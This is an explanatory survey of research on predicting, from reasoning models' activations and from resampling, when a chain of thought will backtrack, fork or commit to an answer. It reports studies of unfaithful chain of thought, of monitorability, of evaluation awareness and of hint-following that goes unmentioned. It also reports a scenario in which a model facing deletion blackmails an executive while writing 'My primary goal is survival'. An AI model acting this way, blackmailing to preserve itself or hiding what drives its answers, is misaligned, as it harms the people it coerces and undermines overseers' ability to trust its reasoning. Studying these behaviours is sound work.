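# Predicting from a language model's activations when its reasoning will turn back or take a branch

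## What is to be predicted, and from which internal signals

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought seldom goes straight from question to answer. The model proposes an answer, rechecks it, abandons a method, or chooses one of several. Researchers have tried to predict these moves before they appear in the text, using the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Accurate predictions would make it possible to stop reasoning that no longer changes the answer, and perhaps to catch harmful reasoning early.

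Here is a short trace (one complete chain of thought for one question), invented for illustration. The question is what 27 times 14 makes.

> 27 × 10 = 270, and 27 × 4 = 98, so the total is 368. Wait, let me check that. Alternatively, 14 × 30 = 420, and taking off 14 × 3 = 42 leaves 378. So 27 × 4 must be 108, and 270 + 108 = 378. The answer is 378.

The sentence ending in 368 is an answer proposal, meaning that it states a candidate at which the model could plausibly stop. The model turns back at "Wait". It could then redo 27 × 4 or compute the whole product another way, and at "Alternatively" it takes the second branch. Commitment, the state in which further reasoning no longer changes the answer, is harder to locate because it can occur before the last sentence, where it appears in the text. If we cut the trace after "leaves 378", let the model continue a hundred times and get 378 every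 time, the model had already committed by that point.

A model can write a great deal after it has reached an answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It gave 13 solutions in 901 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the first was complete after 39 tokens. On three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, when the two models they studied reached the right answer, the first solution already contained it more than 92% of the time.

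Papers also define turning back in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of it. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) count any local reconsideration, retraction or re-derivation, and grade its severity segment by segment in 6,000 traces. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) does not rely on words, because its models reason in internal steps that they never write out. It counts a run as turning back when one answer leads for at least three steps, and a different answer then leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. By that rule, one model variant turned back in 32% of its runs. A "Wait" followed by a successful check of the same result would count under a word list but not under this rule, so a probe that does well on one definition may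 do badly on the other.

### Why look inside the model

Long traces became common with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, had taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought hidden. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning models and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, without worked examples, rewarding only correct final answers in the right format. During training its responses grew longer, its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. While solving the equation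 √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the step where it had first squared both sides. Because the models were public, outsiders could record their activations around such a sentence.

Activations are the obvious other place to look when the text of a chain of thought does not reflect what determines the answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought unfaithful. OpenAI had suggested that a hidden chain of thought would let people "read the mind" of the model, assuming the text is faithful and legible, but that assumption does not always hold. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in the reasoning of R1 models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the text never corrected the error, and the models corrected it openly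 in fewer than 6%. The text does not show how the other right answers were reached despite the error. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, still recommended monitoring the text, but warned that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

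### From activations to a prediction

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token i in its vocabulary it computes a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "so the total is 368", the token "Wait" might have a probability of 0.3. Two runs with the same words up to that point, and hence the same activations, can continue with different tokens. If this difference abruptly shifts the probabilities of the final answers, the position is a forking point. The random draw limits how accurate any forecast made before it can be. In this example, the best yes-or-no forecast of whether "Wait" comes next is "no", which will be wrong 30% of the time.

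The scores come out of a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a running vector of some thousands of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step at layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

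where h′(ℓ) is the sum of the first two terms. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens; the MLP part, a small network, transforms the vector at each token separately. "Activations" is the general name for all these internal numbers, and most studies read them from the residual stream.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The linear kind computes

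ŷ = g(W·h + b)

with W and b learned from labelled examples and g a function that turns the raw result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property W is a single row of weights w, and g can be the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Take a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1.5. Then w·h = 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, adding b gives 1, and the logistic function returns 0.73, which the probe reports as a 73% chance that, say, the model is about to turn back. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token, and so combines a whole stretch of text into one reading.

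A cruder method, difference in means, needs no fitting. It takes the average activation just before the model turned back and subtracts the average from places where it went straight on. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference-in-means direction is v = (2, −1), and the projection of a new activation onto v serves as a score. Researchers can also use v for steering, where they replace an activation h with h + αv during generation and check whether "Wait" becomes more frequent.

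The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 at two places where the model then turned back, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at three where it did not. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

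AUROC does not account for how rare an event is, which matters here because backtracks are rare. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to label the steps of DeepSeek-R1's traces on multiple-choice exam questions. In the traces where their probe was not confident throughout, about 3 steps in 1,000 were backtracks in the narrow sense, and another 33 were reconsiderations. A probe that caught 90% of those backtracks and raised a false alarm on only 5% of the other steps would have an AUROC above 0.9, but it would produce about 50 false alarms for every three backtracks it caught.

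### Readable is not the same as used

When a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but it may be information that no later layer uses, or the probe may have found something that only tends to accompany the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore advises using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. A flexible enough probe can even find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues want a control run with random labels and count only the accuracy above that control.

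In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer. They studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, to rank features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The tops of the two lists shared only about 12% of their features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. These percentages come from one model on a task with one-word answers,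 so they can't be assumed to hold for long reasoning, but the method would apply there too.

A direction that can make a model turn back does not always reliably predict when the model will do so on its own. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that adding a particular direction to a small reasoning model's activations makes it write "Wait" far more often. When they used the same direction as a probe, it was present at many points where the model did not turn back and absent at some where it did. They suspect that the direction is one of several triggers.

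How would one show that a model uses a signal? One way is to delete it. Amnesic probing removes from the activation its component along the probe's direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether behaviour changes. If it does, that is evidence of use, provided the deletion has not damaged something else. If it does not, the model may simply hold the same information in a second place.

Steering is the more popular test, but its success is only partial evidence that the model itself uses the steered direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that the steering vectors that changed two models' answers were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change that occurs naturally when the model does the task. When scaled down to natural size, they had little effect. The full-length vectors therefore changed the answers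 without recreating the state the model normally passes through. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the mathematical objection that many directions in activation space have no effect on the output, so adding any of them to a working vector gives another that works just as well.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to write down the state of a small system after every move, then altered the internal record of one state without changing the printed text. The model's next step followed from the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. The test is convincing because the system's rule determines what should happen next, but no such rule exists for turning back in ordinary prose.

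A probe can still predict that a turn is coming even if the signal it reads only correlates with the cause, as long as that correlation holds.

### Four questions, and what "well enough" would mean

Predicting a model's reasoning can mean predicting its next move, its final answer or its outcome distribution, or identifying the mechanism behind a move. At "so the total is 368" in the multiplication trace, we could predict whether the model will turn back in the next sentence, or whether it will end on 378. We could also predict the outcome distribution, which is the share of continuations from this point that end on 378, on 368 and on anything else. Researchers measure it by resampling, which means cutting the trace and letting the model continue many times. Finally, we could ask what computation produces the "Wait".

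A probe might confidently predict a final answer of 378 while the moment of the correction still depends on which token is sampled. On easier exam questions, Boppana and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's final choice from its activations near the start of the trace. But when they looked for shifts in that reading within ten steps of a reversal in the text, the pattern varied with the model, the questions and the width of the window. Predicting only the most likely final answer also leaves out how likely it is. Two problems could each have the same most likely answer, with a probability of 95% in one and 55% in the other, but only in the second would a rerun often end in a different answer. Whether the answer is correct is a separate target. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains separate probes on the correctness of the final answer, the share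 of continuations from a given step that come out correct, and the step where the reasoning fails.

What counts as good enough depends on the question.

| Question | Accuracy | Lead time | Transfer | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | AUROC, plus false alarms per true alarm | Tokens or sentences before the turn | Other subjects, and turns without "Wait" | Over a predictor given the same text so far |
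| Final answer | Share of traces where the forecast matches the model's answer | Share of the trace still unwritten | Other question formats and difficulties | Over a reader who may reply "not yet clear" |
| Odds over answers | Distance from the shares found by resampling | Distance ahead of a shift in the odds | Questions with other sets of answers | Over odds estimated from the text |
| Mechanism | Whether interventions have the predicted effect | Whether the cause precedes the turn | Other models, same account | Whether it explains turns the text does not |

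How far ahead a probe predicts a turn deserves more attention than its accuracy alone. One token before "Wait", the model's output probabilities already give the exact odds of that word, so a probe that detects the turn only at that point is redundant. A probe that predicted the turn a sentence earlier would be useful, but many tokens would still have to be sampled at random before the turn.

Signals fail to transfer between datasets often enough that a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports on a direction meant to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. The direction scored 0.931 on one set of reasoning problems but below chance on WildChat, and its median score over four sets was 0.485.

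The comparison with text is the hardest to do fairly. The activations are a fixed function of the text so far, so in principle a text predictor with unlimited computing power could work out anything a probe finds. In practice, the question is whether the probe beats a good text predictor. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, probes beat a simple word-count classifier modestly before the reasoning began and substantially after it. But that classifier used only the prompt, so the later gap may come partly from the words of the reasoning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which is about predicting events in stories, sets a stricter standard. Its text predictors use the same stories, targets and distances ahead as the probe, stop at the same character as the activations, and start from a strong text-embedding model. The probe has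 to beat two of them. Even if it does, a better text predictor could still close the gap.

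## Resampling studies: where reasoning can still go another way

Researchers can check a probe's forecast of the outcome distribution by resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from the same point in its reasoning. The spread of answers shows whether the outcome is still open at that point, and it limits how accurately any forecast made there can predict a single run's answer. Resampling uses only the text, so it doesn't show what the activations contain.

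### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, asked whether a single token can change where a text ends up. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, begins with a base trace, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. At each position t they list the tokens the model could plausibly have written there, up to ten of them and each with a probability of at least 5%. They put each of these tokens in turn after the text so far and let the model finish the trace 30 times. A second language model extracts the final answer from every continuation, and two weighted sums turn the answers into the outcome distribution oₜ:

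oₜᵢ = Σₛ qₛ R(s)

oₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ oₜᵢ

R(s) is a list with a 1 for the answer that continuation s reached and a 0 for every other answer. The weight qₛ reflects how probable that continuation was (it would be 1/30 if all continuations counted equally), and pᵢ is the probability of token i at position t. oₜᵢ is the probability of each answer once the model has written token i, and oₜ is the probability of each answer just before it chooses that token.

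In the earlier example of multiplying 27 by 14, suppose with invented numbers that after "27 × 4 =" the model writes 108 with probability 0.6 and 98 with probability 0.4. From 108, 29 of 30 continuations end on the correct answer, 378. From 98, 12 of 30 do, because the model sometimes corrects the error later. Counting continuations equally, the probability of ending on 378 is 0.6 × 29/30 + 0.4 × 12/30 = 0.74 just before the token, and it falls to 0.40 once the model has written 98.

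The last step is to find abrupt changes. Bigelow and colleagues reduce oₜ to a single curve, its distance from the distribution at the start of the trace, and fit a statistical model that divides the curve into straight segments at change points. They accept that a trace has any change points only when the data support at least one over none by more than nine to one.

The study applied this method to GPT-3.5, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of traces with a change point ranged from zero on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of four names, with 27% on grade-school mathematics and 43% on exam questions. On a question about an actress born on a certain date, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. On a physics question, the odds collapsed when the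 model began a number with 9, which had a probability of 54%, compared with 29% for 8. Some forks occur at choices that look trivial, as in a word problem where the leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by".

The team also estimated how likely a run is to reach its end without sampling any token that would greatly shift the odds. The averages per task were between 13% and 33%. Small risks at many tokens can produce figures this low. For example, if forty tokens each carry a 5% chance of a diversion, a run has a 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, chance of avoiding them all.

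### How much of the movement is noise

Thirty continuations are a small sample. If an answer's true probability is 50% and there is only one plausible next token, the measured share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. Neighbouring positions can then differ by 10 or 20 points by chance, so a plot of the raw shares looks as if every word affects the answer.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each plausible token, which reduces that error to 3.5 points. They used two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 questions from tinyMMLU, a condensed set of multiple-choice exam questions. For two of the questions, they sampled up to 1,000 continuations. They cut the traces of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model and writes more, so they cut its traces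 at every sentence. The dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens.

With that many samples most of the jaggedness disappeared. The curves ran flat or drifted slowly, and broke sharply only at a few forking points. The team also checked how fast the disagreement between independent batches of continuations shrinks as the batches grow. They measured it by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

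TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

If the distance came from sampling noise alone, it would fall in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, giving a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The fitted slope was −0.49. This agreement shows how large the noise is, but it does not show that the underlying odds are smooth, because independent draws follow the same law whatever the shape of the true curve.

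Better evidence comes from a smoothing method designed to reduce the number of samples needed. It first finds the change points, then pools the answer counts of neighbouring positions within each segment, giving nearer positions more weight. With 30 continuations at every token, the smoothed estimates were as accurate as raw estimates from 7.3 times as many continuations. The factor was 3.3 with cuts at every fourth token, and 3.1 for the reasoning model. If neighbouring positions within a segment had different odds, pooling them would have made the estimates worse. Pooling without first finding the change points blurred the estimates at the forks.

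These results come from questions with four possible answers and continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek, which is short for current reasoning models. The method is also weakest around the largest forks, where a forecaster would most want it to work. It improves the estimates around forks of at least 0.10 in total variation distance, but the advantage disappears around forks of 0.15 (35 questions), and the method does slightly worse than raw counts around forks of 0.20 and above (21 questions). Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used for development. An AI agent called Silico did the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

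The results are less tidy on harder problems. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the potential, their term for the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. They tested six models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, drawing 128 continuations of up to 32,000 tokens from each cut. On AIME problems, the potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model. Between 5% and 41% of correct traces contained a tangent, a sharp drop in potential after the model took an approach that looked promising but led nowhere. On a programming benchmark, the potential rose steadily in 42% to 73% of correct traces.

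The two results are compatible, because the potential can fall gradually over a paragraph without a fork at any one token. Sampling error may explain small dips in the potential, since the standard error with 128 continuations is 4.4 percentage points at even odds, but it does not explain the large ones. *Forking Fast* shows that on short exam questions the odds seldom change from one token to the next, but they could still change a good deal over a long trace.

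A reader also can't easily tell from the text where the odds will change. Bachmann and colleagues show a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving a problem about a woman's walk to a coffee shop. The potential barely rose when the model set up two equations and solved them for her speed, which most people would call the hard part. It rose when the model put the speed back into an equation to find how many minutes she spent in the shop.

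### Which sentences decide the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, work with whole sentences. They cut a trace just before a sentence, let the model write a different one and carry on to the end, and repeat this 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors, and compare their answers with those from runs that keep the original. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions,

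D(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

with p for the runs without the sentence and q for the runs with it. It is zero when the sentence makes no difference. If an answer has a 60% share without the sentence and 90% with it, and there is only one alternative answer, the divergence is 0.31.

They applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on ten competition problems. Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or go back mattered most. Calculation makes up about a third of all sentences, but much of it follows from a choice already made, and the model produces it again on a rerun.

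One case from the resampling studies shows a model turning back. The question asks how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three bits (110) and the other four digits take four each. The model first proposes 20, counting four bits for all five digits. The expected accuracy declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck, and jumps at sentence 13, where it starts converting the number to decimal. Choosing a method that would expose the error therefore seems to have mattered more than deciding to check. The model notes the conflict between 20 and 19 only around sentence 43, thirty sentences after the jump. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, doesn't detect the change at sentence 13 because the model has no new result yet.

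Replacing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they must resample before an idea stops reappearing, and call this number the idea's resilience. They then recompute the divergence using only runs in which nothing similar to the sentence appears later.

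Macar and colleagues tested this on a scenario in which an email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at five o'clock, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their measured importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, about the effect of moving a probability from 50% to 53%. Sentences that form a plan had clearly more influence. The simpler measure, which lets ideas come back, had shown little difference between kinds of sentence. The result is evidence against the survival talk causing the blackmail, but, as they also note, the activations could still carry a motive that the text leaves out.

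They compared ways to edit a trace. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt, or sentences taken from other traces, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, some insertions removed blackmail entirely. The model ignored a sentence from outside in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11% for its own. When testing a suspected fork, a weak response to an artificial edit is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning had already settled.

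Some influences change a model's answer gradually rather than at a fork, so a detector that looks only for abrupt changes would miss them. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentences of that trace under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied piece got longer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

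They also found that a sentence can predict an answer without influencing it. In a test where a model decided whether to interview job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but writing it had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already produced it. A probe could score very well on such sentences without identifying the points where the reasoning could still go another way.

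*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that resampling changes everything after the cut, so it measures a sentence's effect on the final answer but cannot trace its effect on a particular later sentence.

### Finding decision points without rerunning everything

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens needed for one curve is roughly half the product of the number of continuations from each cut, the number of cuts and the length of the trace. A trace of 10,000 tokens with 100 cuts and 100 continuations from each would take 50 million tokens. This is one reason to try predicting a sentence's importance from activations, as *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* does with probes.

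Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, is a marker that takes less computation. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) recorded the entropy along one solution to each of 500 problems and resampled at different points. Resampling at points in the top tenth for increase in entropy led to more varied text and conclusions than resampling at points in the bottom tenth. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) also selects forking points without mapping a whole trace. On AIME problems, 83% of these points fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, and the tokens were often small pieces of notation such as "=", "−" or a single digit. High entropy alone does not establish a fork, however, because the probability may be split between two phrasings that lead to the same answer.

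Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, avoids resampling altogether and intervenes on attention within a single fixed trace. The method first scores every position:

score = H + (1 − m) + 0.5 J

H is the entropy, m is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and J is the difference between the average predictions over the five tokens before the position and the five after it. Chang takes the eight highest-scoring positions as pivots. At each pivot, the method blocks the model's attention to one earlier 16-token chunk, without changing the text, and records how the next-token log-probabilities change. A chunk gets a high score if blocking it pushes the predictions away from the direction the trace took between its first and last pivots.

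Across four small reasoning models and 24 problems, the most influential 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total influence. With one of the models, on 355 of 500 competition problems, blocking the spans the method picked out changed the predictions more than blocking random spans of the same length. The most influential chunks typically set a strategy or imposed a condition on the solution, though Chang's description comes from reading examples. It fits what Bogdan and colleagues found about planning.

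The method is an incomplete guide to forks. It measures changes in the next token's probabilities, which may not change the answer, and Chang did not compare its rankings with resampling. Blocking a chunk at the pivot also doesn't remove the information that later tokens have already taken from it. The rankings depend heavily on the number of pivots. Rankings made with four pivots had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the original rankings, which used eight. Because J uses the five tokens after a position, the score can be used to locate a turn in a finished trace but can't be used to predict one.

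### The limit that the random draw sets

Suppose a trace reaches a point where the next token can go two ways, and the only possible answers are A and B. With probability 0.6 the model writes a token after which 90% of continuations end in A. With probability 0.4 it writes another, after which only 10% do. Before the token, the share that ends in A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

so the best guess is A, and it is right 58% of the time. After the token the best guess is A on one branch and B on the other, and it is right 90% of the time on both.

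No prediction from activations recorded before the draw can beat 58% accuracy, because the activations determine the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 but not which token the software draws. In the notation of Forking Paths Analysis, the highest possible accuracy before the token is drawn is the largest entry in oₜ. After the draw, it is the average over tokens of the largest entry in each oₜᵢ, which is never lower. If a probe scored 75% on many such points, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the experiment, such as recording the activations one token too late.

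At a fork, a probe should therefore predict the probability of each outcome. A probe that gave A 95% would be right as often as one that gave it 58%, and only a comparison with the resampled shares would show that the first was badly overconfident. Those shares also have sampling error, so with 200 continuations, a difference of two or three points between two probes at a single position means little.

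The ceiling also depends on how the software draws tokens. It usually divides the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, and a low temperature favours the most likely token. A temperature of 0.5, for example, changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. If the software always takes the most likely token, the text so far determines the answer. *Forking Fast* sampled at a temperature of 1.0, Macar and colleagues at 0.7 and Bachmann and colleagues at 0.6, so the same model could look more or less predictable on the same question in each study.

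Could a probe at least tell which way the odds are about to move? Bayes' rule rules that out too, for a probe that already knows the odds. Let f be the current probability of a correct final answer, and let p₁(c) and p₀(c) be the probabilities of the next token c in runs that will end right and wrong. After the model writes c, the probability becomes

f′ = f p₁(c) / [f p₁(c) + (1 − f) p₀(c)]

The denominator is the overall probability of c. Multiplying f′ by it and summing over all tokens gives f × Σ p₁(c), which is f. On average, then, f′ equals f, so any possible rise is balanced by a chance of a fall. Bachmann and colleagues use the same rule to prove that the average can only rise or stay level among runs that turn out correct. Because this result concerns an average over many runs, any single run can still fall, though they describe their erratic curves as going against it.

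A flat curve indicates a settled answer only if the odds of one answer are also close to 100%. In the physics example from GPT-3.5, the odds stayed divided for most of the trace and then collapsed to one answer at a single digit. On a flat but divided stretch like that, even a perfect probe would output the same divided odds after each sentence until the model sampled the token that decided the answer.

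Where a fork occurs is easier to predict than which way it goes. Whether the next token is a fork depends only on the text so far, so the activations could in principle show it. Whether the model reaches a fork several sentences ahead also depends on the tokens sampled in between. When Bigelow and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, they suggested that forks might be predictable from activations without any sampling.

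## Probing studies: reading the coming answer from activations

A year later, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* by checking whether a probe can recover the outcome distribution from the activation at a single token. If it can, one small calculation would replace the millions of tokens sampled per trace.

The researchers gave Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, ten word problems from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and told it to think step by step. They estimated the outcome distribution at each token by resampling, then trained a linear probe to predict that distribution from the residual stream at the same token. They scored each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the resampled distribution. On held-out tokens, the divergence averaged 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 1.53 for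 spreading the probability evenly over the answers and 0.85 for putting all of it on the most common answer. If the true odds are 60 to 40, a forecast of 80 to 20 has a divergence of 0.10. The 0.85 figure is a less reliable baseline because the divergence can be infinite when a forecast rules out an answer that sometimes occurs, so the figure depends on how the calculation avoids this.

### A second model reading the same text

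Any probe that predicts the coming answer may only be picking it up from the text so far, which the activations encode. Once a trace contains "so the total is 368", for example, a probe can predict 368 from that number. Zur and colleagues tested this by running the same text through a second model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and training another probe to predict Llama's outcome distribution from Gemma's activations. Gemma's activations should contain much of what a competent reader would learn from the text, but no information about Llama that isn't in the text. If this probe did as well as the one trained on Llama's activations, there would be no evidence that Llama's activations hold anything beyond a good encoding of the text.

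The Gemma probe's divergence was 0.19, against 0.11 for the Llama probe. In later layers the Llama probe stayed accurate while the Gemma probe got worse. This is evidence that Llama's activations carry some information about its future output that another model does not get from the text.

The difference between the two probes is small, though. Compared with always betting on the most common answer, the Llama probe reduced the divergence by 0.74 and the Gemma probe by 0.66, so about nine-tenths of the improvement was possible without Llama's activations. Gemma is smaller than Llama and comes from another family, so it may encode algebra less well. A larger second model might match the Llama probe.

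The held-out tokens appear to come from the same ten traces as the training tokens. The odds change little between forks, so a probe trained on the tokens on either side of a held-out one can predict well by identifying the passage. The Gemma probe had the same advantage, so this alone doesn't explain the gap between the two. But it makes 0.11 an unreliable estimate of how well the probe would do on a new question.

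### Steering while the answer is still open

Zur and colleagues also tested whether a model is easier to steer when its answer is still undecided. For a target answer, they sampled 500 runs that ended on it and 500 that did not, and computed the difference-in-means vector between the two groups' activations at the token position where it best separated them. They added this vector at a chosen token and every token after it, and let the model finish ten times. They measured steering success as the share of runs that reached the target, minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

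In the main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and Llama has to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama worked out the cost correctly, then wrote "loss" at token 114, and the probability shifted from "3% profit" to "3% loss". Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often before that token and almost never after it. Across the trace, steering success correlated with the current probability of "3% profit" at R = 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales.

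The team concludes that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain, but the evidence is thin. The correlation describes one answer to one question, neighbouring tokens are not independent, and with ten runs per position the measured rate can only change in steps of ten percentage points. The steering experiments covered four questions. The probability of the target answer is also not the same as uncertainty. If the target already has a 95% share, the model is nearly certain, and steering can add at most five percentage points.

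### Following the answer through a large model's trace

Boppana and colleagues used much larger models and thousands of questions, but predicted something simpler, the option that the model finally picks. The models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The four-option questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark that mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

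They compared three ways to predict the final choice from an unfinished trace. An attention probe predicts it from the activations so far. Forced answering cuts off the trace, closes the reasoning and has the same model choose a letter immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the reasoning so far and infers which answer the model will choose, or replies "N/A" if the answer isn't clear from the text.

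The choice of probe mattered a great deal. A linear probe on single tokens was right 32% of the time on MMLU, averaged over all positions, where guessing gives 25%. The attention probe was right 88% of the time. When the team trained the attention probe on random labels it fell to 28%, so it had not simply learned to solve the questions itself. In its simplest form, an attention probe computes a weight aⱼ for every token j and then a weighted sum:

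aⱼ = exp(u·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(u·hₖ)

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ)

The learned vector u determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe reads from it. If u·h is 3 at one token and 0 at two others, the first gets 91% of the weight. The probe can therefore pick out the few tokens that carry the answer, while a linear probe reads only the token it is given.

In the Llama experiment, a linear probe on single tokens did well, but Zur and colleagues seem to have tested it on unseen tokens from traces also used in training, whereas Boppana and colleagues tested on new questions. That may explain much of the difference between the two results, although the models and the targets differ too.

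On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted R1's final answer well above chance from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor caught up only later. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model is already strongly confident but keeps writing without revealing its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually together.

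They measured performativity as the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves over the trace. They also tried stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and using the probe's answer.

| Model and questions | Difference in slope | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as share of full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
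| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

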